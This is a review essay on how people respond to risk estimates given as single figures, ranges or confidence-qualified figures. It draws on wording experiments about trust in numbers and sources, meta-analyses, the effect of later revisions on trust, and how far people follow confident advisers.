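# How audiences respond to point, range and confidence-qualified risk estimates

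## Ways of stating a risk and ways of responding to it

A risk estimate states how likely some harm is, usually as a percentage over a set period. Weather services, doctors, engineers and intelligence agencies produce such estimates. They rarely know the figure exactly, so they must choose whether to give a single best figure, a range, or a figure with a comment on how good the evidence is. Anyone who estimates the risks of advanced artificial intelligence for a government faces the same choice, with few or no past cases to count.

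People who publish estimates disagree about whether to disclose uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describe a tacit assumption among many scientists and policymakers that admitting uncertainty signals incompetence, encourages critics and lowers trust. They contrast this with the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that openness might build trust. Experiments can settle some of this disagreement, but "uncertainty" covers several wordings and "trust" covers several reactions, so a result for one wording and one reaction may not hold for others.

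### One risk in five formats

Suppose engineers inspect an old dam and estimate the chance that it will fail within thirty years. They could report the result in any of these formats.

| Format | Wording | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | "10%" | A figure ready for use in a calculation | Whether 5% or 20% would be almost as defensible |
| Range with a central estimate | "10% (between 2% and 30%)" | The best figure and the limits around it | How good the evidence is |
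| Range without a central estimate | "between 2% and 30%" | The limits | Which figure the engineers think best |
| Point estimate with stated confidence | "10%, low confidence" | A verdict on the evidence | How far from 10% the right figure might lie |
| Point estimate with an unquantified caveat | "10%, though this figure is uncertain" | An admission that 10% is not exact | How uncertain it is, and why |

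A range can be less informative than it looks. In one of the experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues gave people an official estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed in the United Kingdom. Different groups read that the figure lay between 1,448,500 and 1,519,500, between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, or between 1,342,000 and 1,626,000. All three ranges are correct for the same estimate, but they correspond to different levels of confidence that the range contains the true number, respectively 68%, 95% and 99.99%. The texts called the ends of each range "minimum" and "maximum".

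Somebody who reads "between 2% and 30%" about the dam also cannot tell how likely the right figure is to fall outside that range. If the engineers had a 68% interval in mind, they may see about a one in six chance that the right figure is above 30%. If they had a 99.99% interval in mind, 30% is close to a worst case. A confidence interval, which is a range with its percentage attached, removes that doubt but does not show why the range is wide. The 2019 review lists variation between samples, faulty measurement, limited knowledge of the underlying process and disagreement among experts as sources of uncertainty, and any of them could produce the same range.

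### Direct and indirect uncertainty

Van der Bles and colleagues call uncertainty *direct* when it concerns the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and *indirect* when it concerns the quality of the knowledge behind it. In a criminal trial, the probability that the accused is guilty expresses direct uncertainty, while doubts about a forensic expert's competence are indirect. The engineers' range expresses direct uncertainty about the 10%, and their "low confidence" expresses indirect uncertainty.

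An estimate can be uncertain even when the evidence behind it is strong. The review quotes a summary of trials of immunotherapy after cancer treatment, which put the risk of dying in a given period 6% lower with the therapy than without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 17% reduction to a 6% increase, so the therapy might do nothing. Yet the summary rated the evidence "high-quality", the top grade on GRADE, a scale that medical researchers use for indirect uncertainty. A reader could therefore be fairly sure that the interval was sound but still unsure whether the therapy helped.

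The review ranks nine ways of expressing direct uncertainty by precision, from a full probability distribution down to a denial that any uncertainty exists. Ranges come second or third, depending on how much the reader learns about the distribution within them. A bare mention of uncertainty comes seventh, and a point estimate with no mention of it comes eighth. "Low confidence" does not belong in this ranking because it does not describe how far off the number may be.

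The phrase is also ambiguous. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish three things an intelligence analyst might mean by it. The evidence may be unreliable, so that the judgement rests mostly on prior belief. Reasonable people may hold widely different views of the probability. Or the estimate may be likely to change when new information arrives. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning may have studied a close race rigorously, or may know nothing about it. The engineers' 10% could likewise come from instruments inside this dam or from the general record of old dams.

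The second of those meanings is close to a range, so the boundary between direct and indirect uncertainty is not strict. Researchers have converted indirect uncertainty into direct uncertainty by asking experts to turn their doubts about weak medical studies into numerical estimates of likely bias, which widened the confidence intervals.

### Five responses that researchers sometimes run together

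The simplest response is *perceived uncertainty*, which is whether the reader notices that the figure is inexact. In the 2020 experiments, participants rated the number from very certain to very uncertain. This rating serves partly as a check, because a caveat that readers don't notice is unlikely to change their other responses.

*Trust in the number* is how reliable or trustworthy the reader judges the estimate to be. *Trust in the source* is the reader's judgement of the people who produce or report it. Van der Bles and colleagues measured this separately, asking about "the writers of this report" or the civil servants responsible for the figures.

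The remaining two responses concern what people do. *Use of the estimate* means how far a reader relies on it. Suppose a resident first guesses the dam has a 20% chance of failing, sees the engineers' estimate of 10%, and settles on 15%. She has moved half the distance to their estimate, which researchers would record as a weight of advice of 0.5. *Precaution* means spending money or effort to reduce the harm. In a weather study that the 2019 review describes, participants acted as a road maintenance company and decided whether to pay for salting the roads.

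The same resident could respond differently on all five. On reading "10% (between 2% and 30%)", she might see more uncertainty than in a plain "10%", trust the 10% less, and think well of the engineers for their candour. She might still use 10% as her working figure, but buy flood insurance because the risk could be as high as 30%. A survey with a single question about "trust" would record little of this.

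### How a wording experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from randomised wording experiments. A researcher writes versions of a short text that differ only in how they state the estimate, and randomly assigns each participant one to read. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, education, politics and prior trust. If their average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the likely cause.

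In the first of the 2020 experiments, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, some saw an estimate followed by a minimum and a maximum, and the rest saw an estimate with an extra sentence saying it was somewhat uncertain and could be "somewhat higher or lower".

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert the gap between groups into a standardised difference, written *d*. Suppose that readers of "10%" rate its trustworthiness at 4.5 out of 7 on average, and readers of "10% (between 2% and 30%)" rate it at 4.2. Suppose also that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Then

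*d* = (4.5 − 4.2) / 1.5 = 0.2.

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the two groups' ratings mostly overlap. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the bare 10% will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. At 0.8, the figure is about 71.

An experiment needs roughly 390 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a small difference (*d* = 0.2) at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The first 2020 experiment had about 370 for each wording, so a small, non-significant difference there is only weak evidence that the wordings have the same effect. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, later enrolled 10,519 people in a single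 experiment that again measured trust in the number and trust in the source separately.

The method is still limited in scope. In *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) reviewed 413 experimental publications, limiting their search to immediate effects on individuals. Of these, 304 examined the format of the uncertainty and only 14 considered who was communicating it. First reactions to wording are therefore much better studied than, say, the effect of a trusted adviser who gives ranges for years.

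### What a reasonable response would be

A wording experiment can show that stating a risk as a range lowers readers' trust or makes them more cautious, but judging whether those reactions are mistaken requires a standard. The usual standard comes from expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

Suppose that the dam's chance of failing is either 2% or 20%, and that the two are equally plausible. The expected value is

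½ × 2% + ½ × 20% = 11%.

One urn holds 100 marbles, 2 of them red, and a second urn holds 100 marbles, 20 of them red. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has an 11% chance of getting red, the same as from a single urn of 100 marbles with 11 red. For a single decision made now, with nothing further to learn, the best choice is the same in both situations.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, apply an urn argument of this kind to a real case. In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him estimates from about 30% to 95% of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama complained that the discussion produced confusion, and settled on roughly 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a point estimate when choosing between actions, so analysts might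 as well state it.

*Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) shows that consistency requires the point estimate to be the mean of the possible values, not the median, as some had suggested. The difference matters when the range is lopsided. If 2%, 10% and 30% are equally plausible for the dam, the median is 10% but the mean is 14%. A reader who takes more precautions after "10% (between 2% and 30%)" than after "10%" may therefore be reasoning well, unless the engineers have made clear that their 10% is already the mean.

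The width of a risk range starts to matter in its own right when someone can buy more information. Suppose a repair costs £12 million and removes the risk of a failure that would cost £100 million. If the chance of failure is 11%, the expected loss is £11 million, so the owner would do better not to repair the dam. Now suppose a survey could reveal whether the true chance is 2% or 20%, which are equally likely. The owner would repair at 20%, for £12 million, and accept an expected loss of £2 million at 2%. Those costs average £7 million, so the survey is worth up to £4 million. If the engineers already knew that the chance was exactly 11%, the survey would be worth nothing. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, argue that valuing further information is the only valid reason to describe the uncertainty around an outcome.

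That is too strong, because width also matters when estimates are combined. Someone whose estimate could be 2% or 20% should revise it towards another person's well-founded 5% more readily than someone with a firm 11% should. Width also matters for linked risks, such as the failure of a second dam with the same design and the same unknown chance of failure. If that chance were known to be 11%, and the failures were otherwise independent, the probability of both dams failing would be 1.2%. If the chance could be 2% or 20%, the probability is 2.0%, and once one dam has failed, the estimate for the other should rise from 11% to about 18%. Howard makes the same point about nuclear power plants.

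Not everyone accepts the benchmark. Many people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, a tendency called ambiguity aversion, and theorists disagree about whether this is a mistake. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, defends the orthodox view that the distinction between ambiguity and ordinary risk is a matter of perception and that the theory can do without it. Lammers and colleagues argue that theories built on probability do not apply to what they call deep uncertainty, where one can list the possibilities but cannot put meaningful numbers on them, and so cannot calculate an average.

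Officials making public decisions must justify harm as well as predict it. In *Analytic Confidence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser recount how the CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 on a suspected reactor in Syria. Hayden was sure that it belonged to a weapons programme, but he reported low confidence because he could not find the programme's other parts. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, and declined to strike. An official who sets aside a low-confidence estimate may be applying a rule about evidence rather than misjudging the odds.

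The benchmark treats trust in the number separately from trust in its source. Readers who see a range from 2% to 30% have reason to trust the 10% estimate less, and van der Bles and colleagues call such an adjustment reasonable. Readers need a further reason to trust the engineers less, such as that they neglected obvious records or widened the range to escape blame. The engineers did not make the dam harder to assess by admitting the difficulty, and *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that experts owe decision-makers candour about what they do not know. Leaving out uncertainty can also be a reason to trust a source less. In 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, and an official inquiry later found that the dossier had not made the intelligence committee's warnings about the limits of its evidence sufficiently clear.

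## What a numerical range does to trust

*Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (1995), by the psychologists Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, was an early attempt to measure how people judge an agency that reports a risk as a range. They ran three experiments on chemical hazards with 669 university students and staff. Respondents generally took the range as a sign of honesty, but some also doubted whether the agency could do its job. Johnson and Slovic wrote that the honesty "did not seem to offset concerns about the agency's competence" (quoted by van der Bles and colleagues). Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, record the same split, with higher ratings of trust and lower ratings of expertise.

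Trust in a source has parts that can move in opposite directions. In *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, Recchia, Moser and Freeman (2024) use a model that divides trust into judgements of ability, benevolence and integrity. They read Johnson and Slovic as showing that admitting uncertainty can raise perceived integrity while lowering perceived competence, at least for some people. An official who fears looking incompetent and a philosopher who expects openness to build trust could then both be right about the same reader. In most of the larger experiments since Johnson and Slovic's work, participants have rated only how trustworthy the source is, which could hide such a split.

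### Ranges and caveats in British news texts

Van der Bles and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people, then a field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. The ranges in the first experiment were fairly tight. Readers learned, for example, that India had an estimated 2,226 tigers, with a minimum of 1,945 and a maximum of 2,491. The unquantified caveat told them only that the estimate "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were the average ratings across the experiment's three topics, with trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

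| Version | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain, but trust in the number fell by only 0.21 points, just short of statistical significance, and trust in the writers did not fall. The caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point (*d* = 0.75) and trust in the writers by about a third of a point (*d* = 0.28).

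Readers of the caveat also thought the figure much more uncertain than readers of the range did, although both wordings described the same uncertainty, about 5% either way for unemployment. People who had to guess what "somewhat higher or lower" meant seem to have guessed something larger, which may explain much of the loss of trust. In an exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that perceived uncertainty accounted statistically for the whole effect of the wording on trust. This analysis relies on correlations between answers from the same person, so it cannot prove that the perception came first. The range also sat in brackets at the end of a sentence while the caveat had a sentence to itself, so some of the caveat's effect may come from being harder to miss.

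The fourth experiment used a politically contested number. 1,050 adults, matched to the British population by age, gender and region, read that 101,000 more people had come to the UK from the EU than had left in 2017. Adding "range between 68,000 and 132,000" did not significantly lower trust in the number, but the caveat lowered it from 3.90 to 3.28 (*d* = 0.42). No wording changed trust in the civil servants responsible for the figure. People hostile to immigration trusted both the figure and the civil servants less, but they did not react differently to the uncertainty.

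The BBC test ran on 15 October 2019, in a live article on the labour market. Each reader saw one of three versions, which said that unemployment "rose to 3.9%", to "an estimated 3.9%" or to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly more uncertain (*d* = 0.19). They did not differ significantly from other readers in their trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist.

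Respondents to this survey also rated the statisticians' competence separately, but their answers did not show the split that Johnson and Slovic reported. Average ratings were 5.44 out of 7 for competence and 5.28 for trustworthiness. People who rated one highly usually rated the other highly, and the range affected neither. The circumstances were favourable, though, because the readers already thought well of the statisticians, the range extended only 0.2 percentage points either way, and three-quarters of those who chose to answer had a degree.

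Pooling the four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues estimated that adding a range to a central estimate changed trust in the number by *d* = −0.15 and trust in the source by −0.03. For the unquantified caveat, the estimates were −0.55 and −0.21. At these effect sizes, a randomly chosen reader of the bare estimate would trust the number more than a randomly chosen reader of the range about 54% of the time, and more than a randomly chosen reader of the caveat about 65% of the time.

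Adding a range significantly reduced trust in the number when the four experiments were pooled, but not in any single experiment, because each was too small to detect the fall reliably. Van der Bles and colleagues recommend ranges with a central estimate because they do not substantially reduce trust. The pooled figures support choosing a range over a caveat, though they still show some loss of trust. No wording significantly raised trust above the level for the bare estimate, so the experiments do not support the hope that admitting uncertainty will build trust, at least in a single message.

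### Width and the missing best figure

If trust in a range depended on how much uncertainty it disclosed, a wide range should reduce trust more than a narrow one. In the second experiment, 877 people read the British unemployment estimate with no mention of uncertainty, with one of three ranges, or with one of three caveats. The widest range was four times as wide as the narrowest, and the caveats said that the figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower.

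Halving or doubling the uncertainty barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was (*p* = 0.055, just short of significance). Trust in the number was a little higher with the least uncertainty than with the middle amount (4.06 against 3.75, averaged over ranges and caveats), but the greatest uncertainty did not differ significantly from either. Trust in the source showed the same pattern, at 4.34, 4.01 and 4.23 from least to most uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers had no context for judging whether 71,000 people either way was a lot.

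The width of a range may still matter. Even the widest of these ranges extended less than 10% on either side of the estimate, whereas in a range from 2% to 30% the upper end is fifteen times the lower. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe an experiment by Longman and colleagues (2012) on the side effects of an acne drug, in which giving a range instead of a single figure made the messenger less credible. A relatively narrow range did not reduce credibility when it came from a local doctor rather than a drug company. The experiment had only 120 participants, and Gustafson and Rice report significant effects only for its widest range. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that people react to width when the range is wide enough and the source has a commercial interest.

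A communicator can also give a range without a best estimate. In the third of the British experiments, 1,200 people each read one of eight versions of a news story about falling unemployment. When the story said unemployment had fallen "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", trust in the number was only 0.10 points lower than when it gave the estimate alone. When the story said "by between 17,000 and 215,000", trust was about half a point lower, a significant fall (*d* of roughly 0.36). This suggests that readers want a best estimate and distrust a source that withholds it.

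The experiment hints that omitting the central estimate may lower trust in the number, but does not establish it. The two range formats differed by about 0.4 points, and with about 150 readers per version, the experiment needed a gap of about 0.46 to tell any two versions apart. Another version, "116,000 (±99,000)", also lowered trust significantly, although it included the central estimate and implied the same limits as the range that did not. When the researchers used the ± format again in the migration experiment, it did not significantly lower trust. The measure is also a problem, because participants rated how reliable "this number" was, and someone who has read only "between 17,000 and 215,000" has no single number to rate. Trust in the source, the civil servants, did not fall significantly below the level for the bare estimate in any version.

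### Twelve countries and a forecast

The British experiments mostly used official statistics that gave readers little reason to be anxious. Between March and May 2020, Kerr and colleagues tested similar wordings on 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a figure that many readers had reason to fear. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. One group also read "range between 10% and 34%", and another read a caveat like the one in the earlier experiments.

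The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the 7-point scale, and the caveat lowered it by 0.26. Trust in the people who produced the number fell by 0.12 points with the caveat. With the range it fell by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. On a standardised scale, the results look like this beside the pooled British ones:

| Change compared with the bare estimate | Range, UK experiments | Range, 12 countries | Caveat, UK experiments | Caveat, 12 countries |
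|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.13 | +0.88 | +0.28 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.55 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

In both the British and the international data, a range slightly reduces trust in the number and barely reduces trust in the source, while a caveat reduces both more. The gap between range and caveat is much smaller in the international data, so the British figures may overstate how much caveats usually reduce trust.

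The effects on trust in the number varied little between countries, except in South Korea, where the range lowered trust more. Kerr and colleagues note that South Korea, Japan and France all score high on an index of how uncomfortable a society is with uncertainty, but the range had no unusual effect in Japan or France.

Somebody could in principle establish a hospitalisation rate, but most risk estimates concern the future. People might distrust a ranged forecast more because it seems doubly uncertain, or forgive it more readily because nobody can know the future. In May 2020 Kerr and colleagues tested this with 2,309 people in the UK. Half read that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week, and half read that about 591 a day were expected to die in the coming week. The ranges were 439 to 698 for the past week and 371 to 1,081 for the forecast.

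Adding a range did not significantly change trust in the number or its source, for either the current figure or the forecast. The caveat lowered trust in the number (*d* = 0.25) but not in the source.

The test is weakened because people who saw the range did not rate the figure as more uncertain than people who saw none. For the forecast, the average ratings were 3.94 with the range and 3.99 without it. Every version contained the word "about", even the one with no statement of uncertainty, and people who saw that version already thought the forecast less certain than the current figure. The experiment therefore shows that printing a range beside this forecast did no detectable harm, but not what happens when a range makes readers doubt a forecast they had thought was firm.

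Caveats also take more forms than the one sentence these teams tested. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted health officials less after reading that the officials were "not exactly sure" how well a flu vaccine would work. They also cite one on British economic growth, in which a warning that the figure would probably be revised as new information arrived did not affect trust in the source. Explaining why a number may change might reduce trust less than simply saying it could be wrong, but two experiments on such different subjects are not enough to show this.

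### A ranged forecast that lowered trust in scientists

Kerr and colleagues report that in *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (2020), by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, people trusted scientists less when a forecast of COVID-19 deaths was a range than when it was a single number. Kreps and Kriner concluded that ranges may be more honest but come "at a cost of eroding public confidence".

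Kreps and Kriner asked about trust in scientists generally, whereas Kerr and colleagues asked about trust in the people who had produced the number. That difference does little to explain the conflicting results. A general attitude should be harder to change with one short text, and in two of the British experiments trust in government statistics as a whole did not change. Kreps and Kriner's use of a forecast is not a sufficient explanation either, because Kerr and colleagues also used one and found no such effect.

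Whether readers saw a central estimate is a more likely explanation. Kreps and Kriner gave readers a range instead of a single number, apparently with no central estimate, while Kerr and colleagues always gave the central estimate and added the range in brackets. Width could also matter, since Kerr and colleagues list Kreps and Kriner's study among those suggesting that people distrust very wide ranges. Kreps and Kriner also studied epidemic models that politicians were fighting over, so readers may already have suspected scientists of guessing or taking sides.

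The British and international results still support giving a forecast as a best figure with a range around it. They give much less support for publishing a wide range with no best figure during a political dispute, so the conflict is narrower than it first appears.

### Three syntheses that disagree

Reviews should in principle show which of these results is typical. Gustafson and Rice checked the first 200 results of 40 searches and found 48 publications, containing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They sorted them by the kind of uncertainty the text described. "Technical" uncertainty meant numbers such as ranges, error margins and probabilities, and "deficient" uncertainty meant a known gap in knowledge, as when an article warns that more research is needed. Disagreement among experts was a separate kind and accounted for most of the harmful effects.

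Gustafson and Rice reported only positive or null effects for numerical uncertainty, a more favorable summary than their own table supports. The first study in the table, by Johnson and Slovic, found a significant negative effect on perceived expertise. Of the seven publications that Gustafson and Rice counted as positive, two found effects on worry or perceived risk but no significant effect on credibility. They also classed the British experiments as showing no harm from numerical uncertainty, even though the pooled data show a small fall in trust in the number. They counted significant results instead of averaging effects, a method that misses harms too small for most single experiments to detect.

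Some studies have found that acknowledging uncertainty can increase trust. In a climate change experiment with 1,174 people, Howe and colleagues (2019) found that including numerical uncertainty made the message more credible, but the gain disappeared when the text also mentioned gaps in knowledge. Nakayachi and colleagues (2018) found that San Francisco Bay Area residents trusted scientists more when an earthquake risk estimate came with an explanation of its limits. People may already expect climate and earthquake forecasts to be inexact, in which case an unqualified figure would look overconfident.

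About as many publications reported harm from disclosing knowledge gaps as reported benefit. In a well-known experiment described by Gretton and Mastroianni, students rated cancer researchers as more trustworthy when the researchers volunteered the limits of their own study. A repeat of the experiment with shoppers found that the admission raised the credibility of the journalists who wrote the articles but not that of the scientists.

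*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) averaged the effects from 43 articles instead of counting them. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly (*d* = 0.09). Numerical uncertainty had no significant effect on credibility but made attitudes slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.15). The effect on attitudes conflicts with Gustafson and Rice's conclusion that numerical uncertainty does no harm.

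Most of the conflict comes from definitions. "Attitudes" are favourable or unfavourable views of whatever the message is about, such as a vaccine or a technology, and someone can come to view a vaccine less favourably without losing trust in the people who report on it. The two teams also defined numerical uncertainty differently. Guo and colleagues included statements that an estimate "could be somewhat higher or lower", while Gustafson and Rice put the same caveat under knowledge gaps. Since that caveat has a more negative effect than a range, counting it as numerical uncertainty makes that category look worse and knowledge gaps look better. The attitude figure also comes from only three comparisons, against 23 for credibility.

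The credibility figure for numerical uncertainty, −0.06, is easier to reconcile with the experiments, which found a small loss of trust in the number and almost none in the source. Guo and colleagues did not separate the credibility of the information from that of its source, so their average should fall between those two results, and it does.

The most recent synthesis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), covers only trust in the source. It combined 28 experiments that compared any kind of uncertainty statement with none. There was no overall effect, and 23 of the 28 experiments had null results.

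Many of the experiments also had faults. Some control texts already contained uncertainty, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Others differed from the uncertain version in ways besides uncertainty. Only seven studies had neither problem, and these too showed no overall effect.

A subtler difficulty is that some control texts expressed certainty while others didn't mention uncertainty at all. Comparing "the vaccine may be safe" with "the vaccine is certainly safe" measures the effect of a confident claim as much as that of a doubtful one. Comparing it with "the vaccine is safe" is a different test, but researchers have treated the two as equivalent. Most of the studies also used invented situations without a real communicator, so participants may have had little trust to lose. According to a summary on the media site Reporterzy.info, 27 of the 28 experiments used fictitious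 news texts, and 15 did not specify who was speaking.

### Whether a null average rules out harm

Small experiments can easily miss a modest fall in trust, so a count of 23 null results out of 28 is hard to interpret without the studies' sample sizes.

The 12-country experiment is more informative. Its 95% confidence interval for the effect of ranges on trust in the source ran from a fall of 0.12 points to a rise of 0.01 on the 7-point scale. An average fall of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation is therefore unlikely for that wording and those readers. The evidence is fairly strong that a modest range with a central estimate reduces the general public's trust in its source very little on average, if at all.

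Even if the average loss of trust is tiny, the loss could be larger in some settings. The meta-analysis by Dries and colleagues used a random-effects model, which estimates the average of true effects that may differ between settings. If that average were exactly zero and the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.15, trust would fall by more than 0.15 in about one setting in six. Dries and colleagues looked for features that separated harmful settings from harmless ones and found none, but they describe that analysis as exploratory, and few of the original studies had identified such features.

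A range can also affect readers differently. If it raised trust by half a point in half of an audience and lowered it by half a point in the rest, the average would not change, but an adviser whose readers all belonged to the second half would lose trust. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, proposed that uncertainty lowers trust most among people whose existing beliefs fit the evidence, which could produce such a split.

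Opposite reactions of that kind should usually make the ratings more spread out. This did not happen in the British COVID-19 experiment, where ratings of trust in the number had a standard deviation of 1.45 among people who saw no uncertainty statement and 1.38 among those who saw the range. Opposite reactions are still possible, because the ratings would bunch together if trusting people became more doubtful and doubtful people more trusting.

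One reader's judgements of honesty and competence, which Johnson and Slovic distinguished, could also offset each other. That matters if the reader later needs one quality more than the other, as when someone choosing a surgeon may care more about skill than candour. The BBC test found no such trade-off, but it was a single test of a narrow range from a respected statistics office. A wide range from an agency with a weaker reputation might still produce one.

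### After the estimate is revised

All of these experiments measured trust immediately after people read a figure, before anything had contradicted it. This favors a figure given without a range, because readers do not find out if it is wrong. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), an interview with the psychologist Charlotte Dries, recounts the argument that scientists and officials overstated their confidence during the pandemic and lost public trust when the evidence shifted. If so, the loss of trust from leaving out a range would appear only later.

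Batteux and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised online trial. Participants read a government representative's statement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, which gave the figure as either a single number or a range. The range had no immediate effect on trust. Participants then learned that the vaccine worked less well than the statement had suggested. Trust generally fell, as Gretton and Mastroianni report, but it fell less among those who had seen the range.

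In *When evidence changes* (2024), Dries, McDowell and colleagues found a similar pattern with a claim that contained no range. They gave 800 people an invented statement from a public health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. Only some versions admitted uncertainty. Admitting it at the start partly protected trust in the authority when the finding later changed. Because the uncertainty concerned whether a link existed at all, the study supports being open about uncertainty more than it supports using ranges.

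A range probably protects trust because it allows for later revision. If engineers put a dam's chance of failure at 10% and later raise it to 20%, the first figure looks like a mistake. Had they reported "10% (between 2% and 30%)", they could point out that the new figure lies within the limits they gave. Kerr and colleagues mention a related finding that people judging intelligence forecasts in hindsight blamed forecasters less, and found them more credible, when the forecasters had given a range instead of a single probability.

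Giving a range instead of a single number initially reduces trust mainly in the number and hardly affects trust in the source. If the estimate is likely to be revised, even modest protection of trust in the source at that point could outweigh the little it loses at first. A range offers no such benefit when nobody will ever check or update the figure.

This protection may have a limit, because Kerr and colleagues ask what happens if the true value falls outside the published range. A source that gave a narrow range and missed could look worse than one that gave a single figure, since it would also have been wrong about its own uncertainty. That would give forecasters a reason to publish wider ranges, which may reduce trust more at the outset. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether trust changes when people hear uncertain estimates repeatedly, as readers of regular risk assessments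 usually do.

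## Whether people follow advice that comes with a range

Ranges slightly reduce trust in estimates, but that doesn't necessarily mean people won't use them. A resident who trusts the engineers' 10% estimate a little less because it comes with a range may still adopt it, since her own guess is worse.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, measured both trust in an adviser and use of the advice. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs, showed them an adviser's answer and let them revise. Participants then rated the adviser's competence, reliability and similar qualities. These ratings correlated at only 0.44 with how far people had moved their guesses, and at 0.20 in a second experiment with 377 people. Squaring the correlations shows that the ratings statistically account for about 19% and 4% of the variation in the advice's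 influence.

Some of that gap may come from measurement error, since a noisy measure of influence would weaken any correlation. Sah and colleagues also suggest that people may not notice what sways them, and that credibility and influence may have partly different causes.

Sah and colleagues measured influence with a version of the weight of advice. Suppose someone first guesses 10, sees advice of 30 and settles on 16. Then

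weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (16 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.30.

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. The version that Sah and colleagues used ignores the direction of movement, so someone who went from 10 to 4 after advice of 30 would score 0.30, the same as someone who went from 10 to 16. The measure can't be calculated when the first guess equals the advice, because it divides by the difference between them. Other experiments ask people to choose between their own forecast and the adviser's, and pay them if the one they submit is accurate.

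### Why confidence persuades

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers' forecasts of how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so about 70% of the stocks he gave a 70% chance of rising did rise. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, even though both advisers correctly predicted the direction of the same number of stocks.

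Price and Stone explain this by a *confidence heuristic*, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. People who use it can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose two advisers favour the same 24 stocks, of which 17 rise. One gives every stock a 95% chance of rising, and the other gives each 70%. A common measure of error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0. The first adviser scores 0.27 and the second 0.21, where lower is better. Someone using the heuristic would still think the first adviser better informed, despite his near certainty about the seven stocks that fell.

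The advantage weakens when people can see an adviser's record. Sah and colleagues describe experiments by Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) on eyewitness testimony, in which an error badly damaged the credibility of a confident witness but did less harm to a hesitant one. In their own experiments, Sah and colleagues had advisers name a ten-pound band and say how sure they were that the stranger's weight fell inside it. Confident advisers averaged 95% and unconfident ones 30%, regardless of whether they were right. In the second experiment, how far people moved towards the advice depended on what they could learn about its accuracy:

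| Information on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free, after each photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Only the differences in the second and third rows were statistically significant. An adviser's confidence also made people less likely to check the advice. When people had to give up a lottery ticket to get information, 35% of those with a confident adviser did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

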